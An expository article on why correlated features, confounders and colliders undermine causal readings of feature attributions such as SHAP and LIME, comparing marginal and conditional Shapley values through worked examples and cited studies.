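# Spurious correlations and confounding as obstacles to causal explanation of model decisions

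## Correlated features, hidden causes and the question an explanation answers

A predictive machine-learning model takes in features, variables that describe a case (such as a person's income, a blood value or a pixel in a scan), and returns a prediction Ŷ, its estimate of the true label Y. When a model rejects a loan application or flags a scan, people often ask which features led to that result. Feature attribution methods give each feature a number for its share in the prediction. These numbers become hard to interpret when features are correlated, and harder still when the correlation comes from an unrecorded cause. Correlated features carry much the same information, so a model can predict well from any of them, including one that has no influence on the label.

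Zapata Gonzalez (2026), in *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support*, simulated a factory in which a feature correlates with energy use without directly affecting it. Each record describes a production batch by its size, a material property, a productivity index, the number of workers (personnel) and the energy consumed. Only size and productivity directly affect energy in the simulation's equations. Personnel correlates with energy because batch size influences both.

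Zapata Gonzalez trained six kinds of model on 8,000 batches, with every recorded variable as input. All six predicted energy use fairly well on 8,000 new batches, with a total error between 0.2 and 7.8 percent of the total energy used. The same models had errors of 8.7 to 42.4 percent when used to predict how much energy the factory would use if every batch had a size of 300 units. The largest error, which is also the easiest to explain, came from symbolic regression, a technique that searches for a short formula to fit the data. The formula it found contained only productivity and personnel. Its error on the new batches was 0.7 percent, because personnel is a good stand-in for size as long as the factory runs as usual. But the formula had no term for size, so setting size to 300 could not change the prediction.

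Models of the same six kinds that used only each variable's direct causes had errors of 0.3 to 6.2 percent on the what-if question. The comparison somewhat favors these models because Zapata Gonzalez supplied the true causal structure, which analysts of a real factory would not have. Zapata Gonzalez also carried the new batch size forward to the variables it influences, which was not done for the first group, so the gap may not come from personnel alone. On four benchmark datasets the advantage was only six to nine percentage points, and every model's error exceeded 100 percent. Still, an explanation that listed personnel as important would have been right about the factory models, but a manager who cut staff because of it would have saved no energy.

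### Confounders, colliders and interventions

The association between personnel and energy is a spurious correlation. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) explains that in statistics the term covers any association that is not causal, whether it comes from chance or from a third variable. In one of its examples, the moon's phase governs both the tides and the brightness of the night, so tidal range predicts brightness without affecting it. Machine-learning researchers use the term more loosely. Among the 65 papers that Bell and Wang coded first, very few relied on a causal definition. Researchers objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, failed on new data, was not one a human would use, or did social harm. For explaining decisions, the useful sense is an association with the label that does not come from the causal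 relation of interest and may vanish in a new setting.

A confounder is a common cause of two variables, as batch size is for personnel and energy. It is hidden when the dataset has no column for it. Most machine-learning research uses "confounder" in a different sense, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out. In a causal graph, an arrow from A to B means that A directly causes B, relative to the variables in the graph, and no chain of arrows leads back to its starting point. A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable, V = f(parents of V, U), where the parents are the direct causes and U stands for everything else that affects V.

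An intervention, written do(X = x), sets the variable X to the value x from outside the system. In the structural causal model, this replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves the other equations unchanged, so X no longer depends on its usual causes.

Made-up numbers show how much observing a variable can differ from changing it. In this example, half of 100 batches are large. A large batch uses 300 units of energy and a small one uses 100, regardless of crew size. Managers usually, but not always, assign large crews to large batches.

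| | Large crew | Small crew | Energy per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large batch | 40 batches | 10 batches | 300 |
| Small batch | 10 batches | 40 batches | 100 |

Let X be the crew and Y the energy. Among the 50 batches with a large crew, average energy is E[Y | X = large] = (40 × 300 + 10 × 100) / 50 = 260. Among those with a small crew, it is (10 × 300 + 40 × 100) / 50 = 140. Someone who sees a large crew should therefore expect 120 more units of energy than someone who sees a small one. If the factory assigned a large crew to every batch, half the batches would still be large, so E[Y | do(X = large)] = 0.5 × 300 + 0.5 × 100 = 200. Assigning a small crew to every batch also gives 200, so the effect of the crew is zero.

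In general, when Z is the only confounder of X and Y and X does not cause Z,

E[Y | X = x] = Σ_z E[Y | x, z] · P(z | x)

E[Y | do(X = x)] = Σ_z E[Y | x, z] · P(z)

The observational and interventional calculations differ only in their weights. The observational calculation weights each batch size by how often it occurs with the crew in question, while the interventional one uses how often it occurs overall.

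The second formula requires data on Z, the batch size. If nobody had recorded it, we would know only that 80 percent of the batches with a large crew used 300 units, compared with 20 percent of those with a small crew. The records would look the same in a factory where a large crew itself raised the chance of high consumption from 20 to 80 percent, and there the effect would be 120 units. Statisticians call such an effect unidentifiable because the evidence and assumptions are compatible with more than one value for it, and more records of the same kind would not help.

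Colliders cause a different problem. A collider is a variable that two others cause, and holding it fixed creates an association between them. Suppose an alarm sounds whenever a batch is large or its material is poor, and each condition holds independently half the time. Size and material are unrelated across all batches, but among those that set off the alarm, every small batch has poor material and only half of the large ones do. Because such associations can improve prediction, even a feature unrelated to the label can receive an attribution, like the "suppressor" variable in *cc-Shapley* (2026).

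The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions into a three-rung "ladder of causation", rising from association to intervention to counterfactuals. *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence* (Carloni, Berti and Colantonio, 2023) illustrates the rungs with a heated apartment. An association question is how likely the apartment is to be warm if we see that the heating is on. An intervention question is how likely it is to get warm if someone turns the heating on. A counterfactual question is how comfortable the apartment would have been if its owner had kept the heating off. Pearl places conventional classification and regression on the lowest rung, association.

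The explanation literature also uses "counterfactual" in another sense. Carloni and colleagues note that a counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to an input that would change a classifier's output. Finding one takes only repeated trials on the model. It does not require knowing, for example, what else would have been different if an applicant had really earned more.

### The model, the world and a person's options

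In the factory, changing the entry for personnel changes the output of the symbolic-regression formula, but changing the actual number of workers does not change energy use. Personnel still correlates with energy use as long as managers staff batches in the usual way. An explanation is therefore hard to judge until it is clear whether it is meant to describe the formula, the causes of energy use, or the correlation.

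An explanation may target the function the model computes from features to Ŷ, or it may target the world that produced the data, where the question is what changes Y. The first target is also causal in a sense, since anyone with access to the model can alter an input and watch the output. The two targets can call for completely different answers. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020) describes a model trained on 20 features of pure noise to predict a label that was also noise. With little data to learn from, the model picked up accidental patterns. SHAP, a widely used attribution method, correctly identified the features the model had come to use. No feature mattered when importance was measured by how much accuracy on new data fell after shuffling that feature's values, which correctly reflected the lack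 of any real relationship between the features and the label.

A model that fits the data well can still give non-causal features as much weight as causal ones. Molnar and colleagues fitted a linear model to simulated data with five features, three of which did not cause the label. The model accounted for 94 percent of the variance in the label, and its coefficients all had absolute values between 0.32 and 0.34.

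Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, ask both whether a feature helps predict Y and whether changing it would change Y. To answer the second question, they rescale each feature to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and use E[Y | do(Xᵢ = +1)] − E[Y | do(Xᵢ = −1)]. They compare SHAP with the true effects in five small causal models. Two rows here come from one of those models.

| Feature | Place in the graph | High SHAP importance? | Would changing it change Y? |
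|---|---|---|---|
| Direct cause X | X → Y | Yes | Yes |
| Mediator X₂ | X₁ → X₂ → Y | Yes | Yes |
| Upstream cause X₁ | X₁ → X₂ → Y | No | Yes |
| Confounded feature X | X ← Z → Y, with Z recorded | No | No |
| Effect of the label X | Y → X | Yes | No |
| Collider C | X → C ← Y | Yes | No |

The upstream cause gets little attribution because the model also receives X₂, which is sufficient for the prediction, and the confounded feature gets little because the model also receives Z. However, including the confounder as an input does not guarantee that a model will ignore the confounded feature. In Zapata Gonzalez's factory example, the models used personnel even though batch size was an input.

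A person who wants a different decision needs to know which changes within their reach would produce it. Nobody can lower their age, for example, and changing one feature may change others. Many lenders meet their legal duty to give reasons by listing the features with the highest scores from SHAP or from LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to the predictions around one case. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, found that this practice can point applicants to features whose change would not get them the loan, and can give reasons even when no change would reverse the refusal. They instead score a feature by the probability that the person could get the prediction they want by changing it. This score still describes the lender's model rather than repayment, so changing a high-scoring feature may lead to approval even if that feature has no effect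 on whether the person repays.

### How a Shapley value divides a prediction

SHAP rests on the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the payoff of a cooperative game among its players. In the version for models, the features are the players. Let N be the set of all d features, and let v(S) be the expected prediction when only the features in the set S are revealed. The share of feature i is then

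φᵢ = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The last bracket is what feature i adds once the features in S are known. Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the fraction in front of it is the probability that exactly those features come before i in a random order. So φᵢ is the average change in the expected prediction when feature i is revealed.

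Suppose a model predicts a batch's energy use from two features, whether the batch is large and whether the machine is old. On a new machine, it predicts 20 for a small batch and 30 for a large one. On an old machine, it predicts 24 for a small batch and 40 for a large one. Half of all batches are large, and half run on old machines, independently of size. How should the prediction of 40 be divided?

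With nothing revealed, the expected prediction is the average of the four, 28.5. Revealing only that the batch is large gives (30 + 40) / 2 = 35, and revealing only that the machine is old gives (24 + 40) / 2 = 32. Batch size therefore adds 6.5 if it is revealed first and 8 if it is revealed second, while the machine's age adds 3.5 if first and 5 if second. Averaging over the two orders gives size a share of 7.25 and age a share of 4.25. The shares sum to 11.5, the difference between 28.5 and the prediction of 40 when both are revealed.

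This is simple when the features are independent, because the size of the batch then gives no information about the age of the machine. When features are correlated, one can average over the unrevealed ones using either their overall distribution (the marginal expectation) or their distribution given the revealed features (the conditional expectation), and the two generally give different shares.

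### Causal misreadings in applied papers

Sarpong and Commey list three claims from applied papers that no standard attribution supports without strong further assumptions.

- **The feature caused the prediction.** An attribution divides the distance from some baseline, and another baseline gives another division. Take a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. Measured from (0, 0), each input gets half the credit; measured from (1, 0), the second input gets all of it.
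- **Raising the feature by one unit would change the prediction by φᵢ.** In the example above, size has a share of 7.25, yet going from a small batch to a large one on the same old machine raises the prediction by 16.
- **The feature with the larger attribution matters more for the underlying phenomenon.** This takes a fact about the model for a fact about the world.

The last of these is common. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, 2024) reviewed 181 business papers that used SHAP or LIME and judged that 42.5 percent read the results as evidence about the data. In leading journals the figure was 16.1 percent. Some papers took a positive SHAP value to mean that a feature promotes the outcome. Others recommended features for that reason, or offered rankings to policymakers as evidence of how to improve the outcome.

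Wang and colleagues then tested whether such readings tend to be right, using 81 simulated datasets with known equations. On average, SHAP and LIME recovered the direction and ranking of the effects well. But on some datasets the scores fell to about 0.5, which for direction is close to guessing, and users usually have little way of knowing in advance which datasets those are. The best warning sign was disagreement among equally accurate models. For SHAP, the similarity of these models' feature rankings correlated at 0.79 with how well a ranking matched the truth. The test was also lenient as a test of causal explanation, because it defined a feature's true effect as what happens when that feature changes and all others stay fixed, which leaves out effects that run through other features.

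A 2026 fertility study, *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, warns that a high SHAP importance for embryo quality or a woman's age is not evidence that modifying either would change the chance of a live birth.

### What high dimension adds

Many datasets have hundreds or thousands of features, but the number alone may not make attributions much less accurate. In simulations by Wang and colleagues, adding features barely affected how well attributions matched the truth, while correlation among features reduced accuracy more than any other property of the data they varied. Flaxman and colleagues, who count a feature's effects through other features as part of its true effect, however, found that the correlation between SHAP values and true effects fell from 0.51 with five features to 0.34 with thirteen in one family of linear simulations.

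Large datasets also tend to contain near-duplicate features. If X₁ and X₂ are equal in every record, the formulas 2X₁, 2X₂ and X₁ + X₂ make identical predictions on all the data, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one. But the first ignores X₂ and the second ignores X₁, so the three respond differently when only one input changes. Something similar happens with trained models. In one of Wang and colleagues' datasets, the same feature ranked first of 20 in one model and eleventh in another, though the models' accuracy differed by at most three percentage points.

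Examples of each combination of features also become scarce. Twenty yes-or-no features allow more than a million combinations, so most datasets contain no case of most of them. Methods that alter some features and leave the rest alone then test the model on cases unlike any in its training data. Molnar and colleagues warn that the model's output on such cases may be a poor guide to its behaviour on real ones. The number of sets S in the Shapley formula doubles with each added feature, and beyond about 20 features software generally has to sample the sets or exploit the structure of a particular kind of model. Chance findings also become more likely. If an analyst runs independent tests on 50 irrelevant features at the 5 percent level, the probability that at least one looks important is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent.

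Grouping features can help when they are correlated. Molnar and colleagues describe a study that related personality to 1,821 features of smartphone use, many of them interdependent. Researchers later scored whole groups of features, such as app use and music consumption, instead of single features.

Some such step is unavoidable with images, because the raw inputs are pixels, while people ask about high-level features, such as fluid in the lung, which reach the model only through many pixels at once. Bell and Wang recount a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues of a pneumonia detector trained on chest X-rays from three hospitals. The model had learned to detect a metal token that technicians lay on the patient at the corner of the image. Technicians at different hospitals placed the token slightly differently, so its placement gave the model a clue to how common pneumonia was at each hospital.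 The token spans many pixels, and the hospital itself is not in the image.

A causal graph over the right high-level features would show which of them influence the diagnosis and which are only correlated with it. But as features are added, the number of possible graphs grows faster than the number of feature combinations and soon becomes too large to check one by one.

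## Explaining the model without a causal graph of the world

An analyst can avoid that search by explaining only the model, whose inputs can be changed without knowing, for example, how income affects savings. Researchers who do this disagree about how to handle correlated features. Some average over the unrevealed features with the marginal expectation, others with the conditional expectation, which takes the revealed features into account. The marginal approach is also called "interventional" or "off-manifold", and the conditional approach "observational" or "on-manifold", where the manifold is the region that realistic inputs occupy.

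### Inputs as causes of the output

Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, imagine a moving company that screens job applicants with a model. The model's inputs include each applicant's gender and ability to lift heavy weights. Both correlate with the hiring decision and with each other, so these correlations cannot show whether the model selects for strength, which the law may allow, or for gender.

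An analyst can find out by experiment. Suppose the model approves 20 percent of the women. The analyst replaces each woman's entry for gender with a random value, leaves her other entries alone, and finds that the model still approves 20 percent. Doing the same with lifting ability increases women's hiring, so for these applicants lifting ability has influence and gender has none. In general, the influence of input i on a quantity Q, such as the share of women approved, is

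influence of i = Q(real inputs) − Q(inputs with i redrawn independently of the rest)

Datta and colleagues tested their influence measure on census data, with classifiers that predict income. They trained one set with gender as an input and one without. For logistic regression, the correlation between gender and the output was 0.218 with gender as an input and 0.215 without, so it revealed almost nothing about whether the classifier received gender. The influence of gender fell from 0.036 to exactly 0, because the measure is always zero for a feature the model does not use.

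Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, express this reasoning with causal graphs. They distinguish the true features of a person or object, X̃₁, …, X̃_d, from the inputs X₁, …, X_d, which are the values someone enters into the algorithm. The two normally coincide, but they are separate variables, since a clerk can enter an income of 50,000 for someone who earns 30,000. In the graph, an arrow runs from each true feature to its own input, and from each input to the prediction Ŷ. The true features may affect one another or share hidden causes in any way, but no input affects another input.

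Now let T be a set of inputs that the analyst fixes at the values x_T. This intervention cuts the arrows from the true features in T to their inputs. The remaining inputs still copy their true features, which do not change when someone types a number into a computer. They therefore keep their overall joint distribution, including any correlations among themselves. The model still applies the function f to whatever it receives, so

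E[Ŷ | do(X_T = x_T)] = Σ f(x_T, x_rest) · P(x_rest) = E[f(x_T, X_rest)]

where the sum runs over all values of the remaining inputs. The right-hand side is the marginal expectation. Someone who merely observed x_T would have to use the weights P(x_rest | x_T) instead, which gives the conditional expectation. The same difference in weights separated observing a large crew from assigning one in the factory example, with the remaining inputs now in the place of batch size. The calculation needs only the model and a sample of inputs. Hidden causes in the world do not matter, because they can reach Ŷ only through the inputs.

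Janzing and colleagues illustrate the difference with the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which ignores its second input. The two features are always equal, and they are 0 or 1 with equal probability. For a case with x₁ = x₂ = 1, the expected predictions are as follows.

| Revealed | Marginal expectation | Conditional expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ = 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
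| Both | 1 | 1 |

With the conditional expectation, x₂ adds 1/2 if it is revealed first and nothing if it is revealed second, so its Shapley value is (1/2 + 0) / 2 = 1/4. This is the same as the value for x₁, even though the model does not use x₂. With the marginal expectation, x₂ adds nothing in either order, so its Shapley value is 0 and x₁ gets the full 1/2.

The attribution of 1/4 to x₂ satisfies the Shapley axiom that a player who never adds anything receives nothing, even though the model f ignores x₂. Janzing and colleagues explain that the axiom applies to the expected prediction v rather than to f. Revealing x₂ raises v from 1/2 to 1, so x₂ adds to v.

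Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, extends the argument to weaker correlations. Take the linear model f = β₀ + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂, with both features scaled to mean 0 and variance 1 and with correlation ρ. The conditional Shapley value of the first feature is

φ₁ = β₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂)

while its marginal value is just β₁x₁. If the model does not use X₁, then β₁ = 0 and the marginal value is 0, but the conditional value is (ρ/2)β₂x₁. Rozenfeld also shows that, for two features, the conditional values are the average of two causal analyses, one that assumes X₁ causes X₂ and one that assumes X₂ causes X₁. Rozenfeld concludes that the conditional approach mistakes correlation for causation and is fundamentally flawed. This seems right if the user takes the values as effects. But a conditional expectation can also describe what someone learns from a feature, and that requires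 no causal link.

According to *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), even Shapley values computed from the true causal graph equal the marginal ones when the features correlate only because of a confounder.

### Inputs that never occur

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, argue for conditional expectations on the grounds that v(S) should approximate the model's prediction when only the features in S are known. The conditional expectation is the approximation that minimizes the expected squared error. In the example above, knowing that x₂ = 1 is enough to be sure that the model predicts 1, but the marginal expectation is still 1/2 because it ignores the dependence between x₁ and x₂.

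Researchers have disagreed about whether SHAP should use conditional or marginal expectations. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, defined it with conditional expectations. These are hard to compute, so their software used marginal expectations instead, which are the same if the features are independent. Aas and colleagues set out to approximate the conditional expectations more accurately. Janzing and colleagues replied that marginal expectations were the right quantity, and that replacing them with better estimates of the conditional ones would make the explanations worse.

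Another objection is that marginal methods can run the model on impossible inputs, because they combine some values from the case being explained with others from unrelated cases. In Rozenfeld's example, the features are a person's age and whether they hold a driver's license, and the method may run the model on a license holder too young to drive. Nothing in training ensures that the model's output on such inputs is sensible. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (Yeh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes an image classifier that tends to output "dog" whenever many random pixels are black. If the method blacks out pixels to represent missing features, its explanation of a dog picture may largely reflect this quirk.

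Two models can therefore agree on every real case and still receive different explanations. Compare f = x₁ with g = (x₁ + x₂)/2, again with x₁ and x₂ always equal. Both models predict 0 when the features are 0 and 1 when they are 1. They differ only on the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur. On these f returns 1 and 0, while g returns 1/2 both times. For the case x₁ = x₂ = 1, the Shapley values are:

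| | Marginal: x₁ | Marginal: x₂ | Conditional: x₁ | Conditional: x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = x₁ | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| g = (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The differences can be much larger. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) point out in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* that if realistic inputs satisfy an equation such as x₁ − x₂ = 0, adding any multiple of the left-hand side to a model doesn't change its output on the data. For example, the model x₁ + 9(x₁ − x₂) makes the same predictions as f on all real cases. Its marginal Shapley values are 5 for x₁ and −4.5 for x₂, even though it predicts only 0 or 1 for real cases.

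A defender of the marginal approach can fairly answer that these are different functions, which would give different outputs if a clerk mistyped x₂. As an explanation of how this particular program works, the values 1/2 and 0 are correct for f. But which of the two functions a learning algorithm arrives at depends on factors such as its starting point and its penalty on large coefficients, so the marginal values may reflect an accident of training.

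Whether this matters can depend on the purpose, as an experiment by Frye and colleagues shows. They trained a neural network on US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for any change in output when the entry for sex changed. The new model was just as accurate as the old one and gave the same prediction for over 98.5 percent of people. The marginal importance of sex dropped to zero, but the conditional values remained similar for both models.

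Frye and colleagues regard the zero as a failure, since the new model treats men and women much as the old one did. Datta and colleagues think the measure should give zero for an input that the model ignores. They look for indirect discrimination by measuring how much each input contributes to the gap in outcomes between groups. In their income classifier, marital status contributed more to the gap between men and women than sex did. So a marginal method can find a stand-in for sex if the analyst measures contributions to the gap and not only the value assigned to sex.

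Frye and colleagues also built a test in which they knew what made each outlier unusual. They generated 10,000 cases with 20 features. In 99 percent of the cases, all 20 features were noisy readings of one hidden variable that was either 0 or 1. In the outliers, the first five features clustered around the opposite value. A detector separated outliers from normal cases perfectly, and a correct explanation of an outlier had to give the five largest Shapley values to those five features. The marginal explanations were wrong a quarter of the time at low noise and two-thirds of the time at the highest noise level. The conditional explanations were wrong far less often.

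The errors arose because the method mixed values from a case near 0 with values from a case near 1, creating outliers that it then fed to the detector. This is perhaps the clearest demonstration of the problem, but the setting favors the conditional approach. An outlier detector responds to the kind of broken correlation that marginal sampling creates, and Frye and colleagues knew the true conditional distribution, which analysts normally have to estimate.

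### Why more features make both problems worse

The simplest estimate of a conditional expectation averages the model's predictions over the records that match the revealed values. Matching records quickly become rare as more values are revealed. With ten independent, evenly split yes-or-no features, only about one record in a thousand matches a given case on all ten.

When measurements are continuous, a person's value for even one feature may match no one else's in the dataset. If this is true of every feature, revealing any one of them leaves only that person's record, so the estimated v(S) equals the final prediction as soon as the first feature is revealed. Each feature is equally likely to be revealed first, so all of them get the same Shapley value, even if the model uses only one. Yeh and colleagues count this among the method's main defects.

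Aas and colleagues instead gave more weight to records that were close to the case on the revealed features. This worked very well when they conditioned on a few features, but with more than about three they did better by assuming that the joint distribution had a particular shape, such as normal. The result then depends on how well that shape fits. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the model's output from partial inputs, a method that scales to images. But Yeh and colleagues proved that a network that minimizes this training error exactly reproduces the record-matching estimate, including its defects. Restricting the network may prevent this, but the restrictions then partly determine the explanation. Sampling from a known conditional distribution avoids the problem but requires 10 to 100 times as many runs of the model, and the distribution is rarely known in practice.

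Marginal sampling requires no such estimate, but its inputs become less realistic as features are added. Suppose the features come in independent pairs, and both features in a pair always have the same value, with yes and no equally likely. We reveal one feature from each pair and fill in the others from a randomly chosen record. The result is a possible case half the time with one pair, but less than once in a thousand tries with ten, because every pair must match.

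Frye and colleagues saw a similar effect with a network trained on images of handwritten digits. When they filled in missing pixels from other images, the network made sensible predictions only if nearly all the original pixels remained. The marginal explanations therefore depended mostly on very large sets of revealed pixels and looked diffuse, while the conditional explanations clearly showed the pen strokes.

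Some researchers have tried to combine the two approaches. Yeh and colleagues propose a value function that accounts for how likely an input is, and *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) restricts the intervention on the inputs to realistic ones. Anyone using such methods needs a way to judge which inputs are realistic, and that also becomes harder as the number of features grows.

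### Near-duplicate features

A patient's weight, waist and body mass index are near-duplicates. Suppose, as an extreme case, that k features are exact copies of one another, and that having at least one of them improves predictions by an amount V, whatever other features are available. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) defines three scores. The first measures how much a feature improves on a model with no features, and gives each copy V. The second measures how much a feature adds when all the others are already available, and gives each copy 0. The third, a Shapley score, averages how much a feature adds over all orders in which the features can be added. A copy adds V only if it comes before all the other copies, which has probability 1/k, so each copy gets V/k.

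A strong predictor recorded in ten versions can therefore rank below a weak one recorded once. Conditional Shapley values for a single prediction behave similarly. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) used health survey data from 25,535 people to train a linear model that predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index to the features to be explained, it received conditional credit and the importance of the other features fell, though the model had not changed. The marginal Shapley value of body mass index was 0.

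The marginal values of near-duplicate features depend more on training. Lasso, a form of linear regression that pushes many coefficients to zero, tends to keep one of a group of correlated features and drop the rest. Elastic Net, a variant with an additional penalty, tends to spread the weight among them. Two analysts with the same data can get different marginal rankings because they chose different penalties.

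Strong correlation can also produce marginal values that are hard to interpret. Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict the age of abalone, a shellfish, from eight features, including four weights and three lengths. Averaged over the data, a feature's Shapley value is meant to be its share of the model's accuracy. One feature had a large negative marginal share, as if it seriously reduced accuracy, while the conditional shares remained positive.

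Explaining the copies as a group removes much of the disagreement. If x₁ and x₂ in the earlier example are always revealed together, the pair gets 1/2 under both models and both kinds of expectation. Aas and colleagues suggest summing the Shapley values within each cluster of dependent features. Molnar and colleagues note that grouping is especially useful when features are highly correlated within groups but only weakly between them. But a group's score cannot show which member the model relies on. If the analyst at the moving company grouped gender with lifting ability, they could not tell from the score whether the model relied on gender.

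### Measured comparisons

Experiments have not settled the dispute, in part because the two sides measure error against different standards. Aas and colleagues simulated three equally correlated features and a linear model. Over 1,000 test predictions, the marginal version of SHAP was less accurate than every alternative they tried once the correlation exceeded 0.05. Janzing and colleagues also used linear models, with simulated data and with smartphone sensor data, and found the marginal values more accurate. These results are compatible because Aas and colleagues measured error against the conditional Shapley value, while Janzing and colleagues measured it against βⱼ(xⱼ − E[Xⱼ]), which is the marginal value for a linear model. Each experiment shows how well one quantity approximates the other, but does not establish which one a user should want.

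Chen and colleagues compared the usefulness of marginal and conditional Shapley values and found that the better choice depends on the task. In one experiment, they trained a model on LendingClub data to predict whether borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and changed up to ten of them, one after another, to the average for all applicants. The predicted risk fell much more when they followed the marginal ranking than the conditional one. This is almost guaranteed for a linear model, because a feature's marginal value is exactly how much the prediction changes when the feature is set to its average. The result does confirm that conditional values can lead applicants to change features that the model ignores. The experiment did not test whether applicants could make these changes, or whether the changes would help them repay.

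The other experiment used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukemia patients. Chen and colleagues picked 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of their activity plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso model and ranked the genes by average Shapley value. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes at each point in the list, probably because Lasso sometimes keeps a gene that merely correlates with a true cause and drops the cause itself. Conditional Shapley values spread credit across correlated genes, which brings the dropped gene back, along with other genes that have no effect on the response. This makes the ranking useful for choosing which genes to test in the laboratory, where a false lead means one more test, but less useful for deciding which gene to target with a drug.

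Frye and colleagues compared both versions of the Shapley value with the effect of training a model without a feature. They used ten yes-or-no features about people's drug use to predict whether they had taken LSD, and trained a separate model for each of the 1,024 possible sets of features. The average gain in accuracy from adding a feature agreed with its conditional Shapley value in the original model. So conditional values can show which features help predict the label without retraining, at least when there are few enough features to estimate the values directly from the records, as there were here.

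In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of Shapley value matters to the people who read the explanations. They compared eight versions, including a marginal and a conditional one. They gave 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts, model scores with or without an explanation and collected 3,735 case reviews. No version made decisions more accurate than the score alone, although explanations made participants more confident. In separate tests of properties such as stability and sparsity, no version was best on every measure. The study suggests that a more faithful attribution will not automatically lead to better decisions. It leaves open whether one version is better for causal questions, because participants were deciding whether a case was risky, not what would change the outcome.

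Most users probably get marginal values without having chosen them. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used version of SHAP for models built from decision trees, compute marginal values by default. It also reports that two packages offering conditional importance scores do not provide confidence intervals with established guarantees. The paper describes marginal sampling's reliance on unrealistic inputs as a drawback for users who want to know which features carry information about the prediction.

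### From the model to the world

Marginal values describe how the output responds to the inputs, so they are suited to checking a program or looking for a forbidden input. Conditional values describe what the features reveal about the output. If the model predicts the label's true probabilities, they also describe what the features reveal about the label, because averaging P(Y = 1 | all features) over the unrevealed features, given the revealed ones, gives P(Y = 1 | revealed features). This is still an association, so even with a perfect model, the number of workers in the factory would get conditional credit for predicting energy use.

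Neither kind of value identifies causes in the world. Suppose a hospital's model is f = x₁, and x₁ and x₂ are always equal in its records. x₁ might cause the illness while x₂ is a harmless by-product, or the other way around. The records are the same in both cases, so the model and all its Shapley values are the same too. A doctor therefore can't use them to decide which of the two to treat.

There are conditions under which an effect on the model does reveal a cause in the world. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, take a yes-or-no feature, switch its input from 0 to 1 while leaving all other inputs as they are, and average the change in the prediction over many cases. They prove that this average differs from zero exactly when the feature is a direct cause of the label, provided that:

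- the data include every relevant variable;
- no feature is an effect of the label, direct or indirect;
- the independences in the data are exactly those that the causal graph implies;
- the model reproduces the true probability of the label for every combination of features.

The idea is that once all the direct causes are held fixed, a feature that is neither a cause nor an effect of the label has nothing left to add. (A real cause could still average out to zero if it raised the prediction in some cases and lowered it equally in others, so the individual changes are worth checking as well.)

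This result is useful because the analyst does not need to know how the features affect one another. For a model that predicts the production of a protein from the activity of 1,000 genes, the analyst only needs to know that the genes act on the protein and not the reverse. That takes 1,000 judgments, each easy for a biologist. Working out the causal order of the genes would take about 500,000 judgments, many of which nobody can yet make.

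The remaining conditions are hard to meet. Zapata Gonzalez's factory models failed the last one because they gave weight to the number of workers. When features are near-duplicates, the data do not even determine the exact probabilities. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal, the data contain no record where x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, yet the test depends on the model's output for that input. The critics' concern about unrealistic inputs therefore also applies to this causal reading.

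Even when all the conditions hold, the test detects only direct causes. An upstream cause scores zero if the model also receives the mediator through which it acts.

Hidden causes are harder to handle because the analyst may not know they exist. Suppose a hidden variable U causes both the label and a recorded feature X. The model will use X as a stand-in for U, and changing the entry for X will change the prediction. Cheng and colleagues accept such stand-ins as reasonable substitutes for the hidden cause. These substitutes are adequate for judging whether a model is responding to something real, but not for someone who wants to change the outcome, because changing X does not change U.

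A hidden cause U can also lead a model to use features that are less directly connected to the label. If another feature W affects X, then X is a collider of W and U. Among cases with the same X, W carries information about U and therefore about the label, so an accurate model will use W too. Cheng and colleagues show that a statistical test can catch the error of treating W as a cause, because W is unrelated to the label when X is ignored. Some other false causes pass the test, although these were rare in their experiments.

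The test does not catch the stand-in itself, because it is correlated with the label. Cheng and colleagues mention the familiar example of ice cream sales, which rise and fall with drownings. If the data omit the weather, a good model will predict more drownings when someone raises the ice cream sales figure, just as it would if ice cream caused drowning.

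## The view that explanations need a causal graph of the features

Marginal methods change one input and hold the others fixed, even though changing one feature in the world often changes others. For example, an employee who earns a degree may reach a senior post sooner. Researchers who want explanations to guide action argue that attributions should include such effects, which requires a causal graph of the features.

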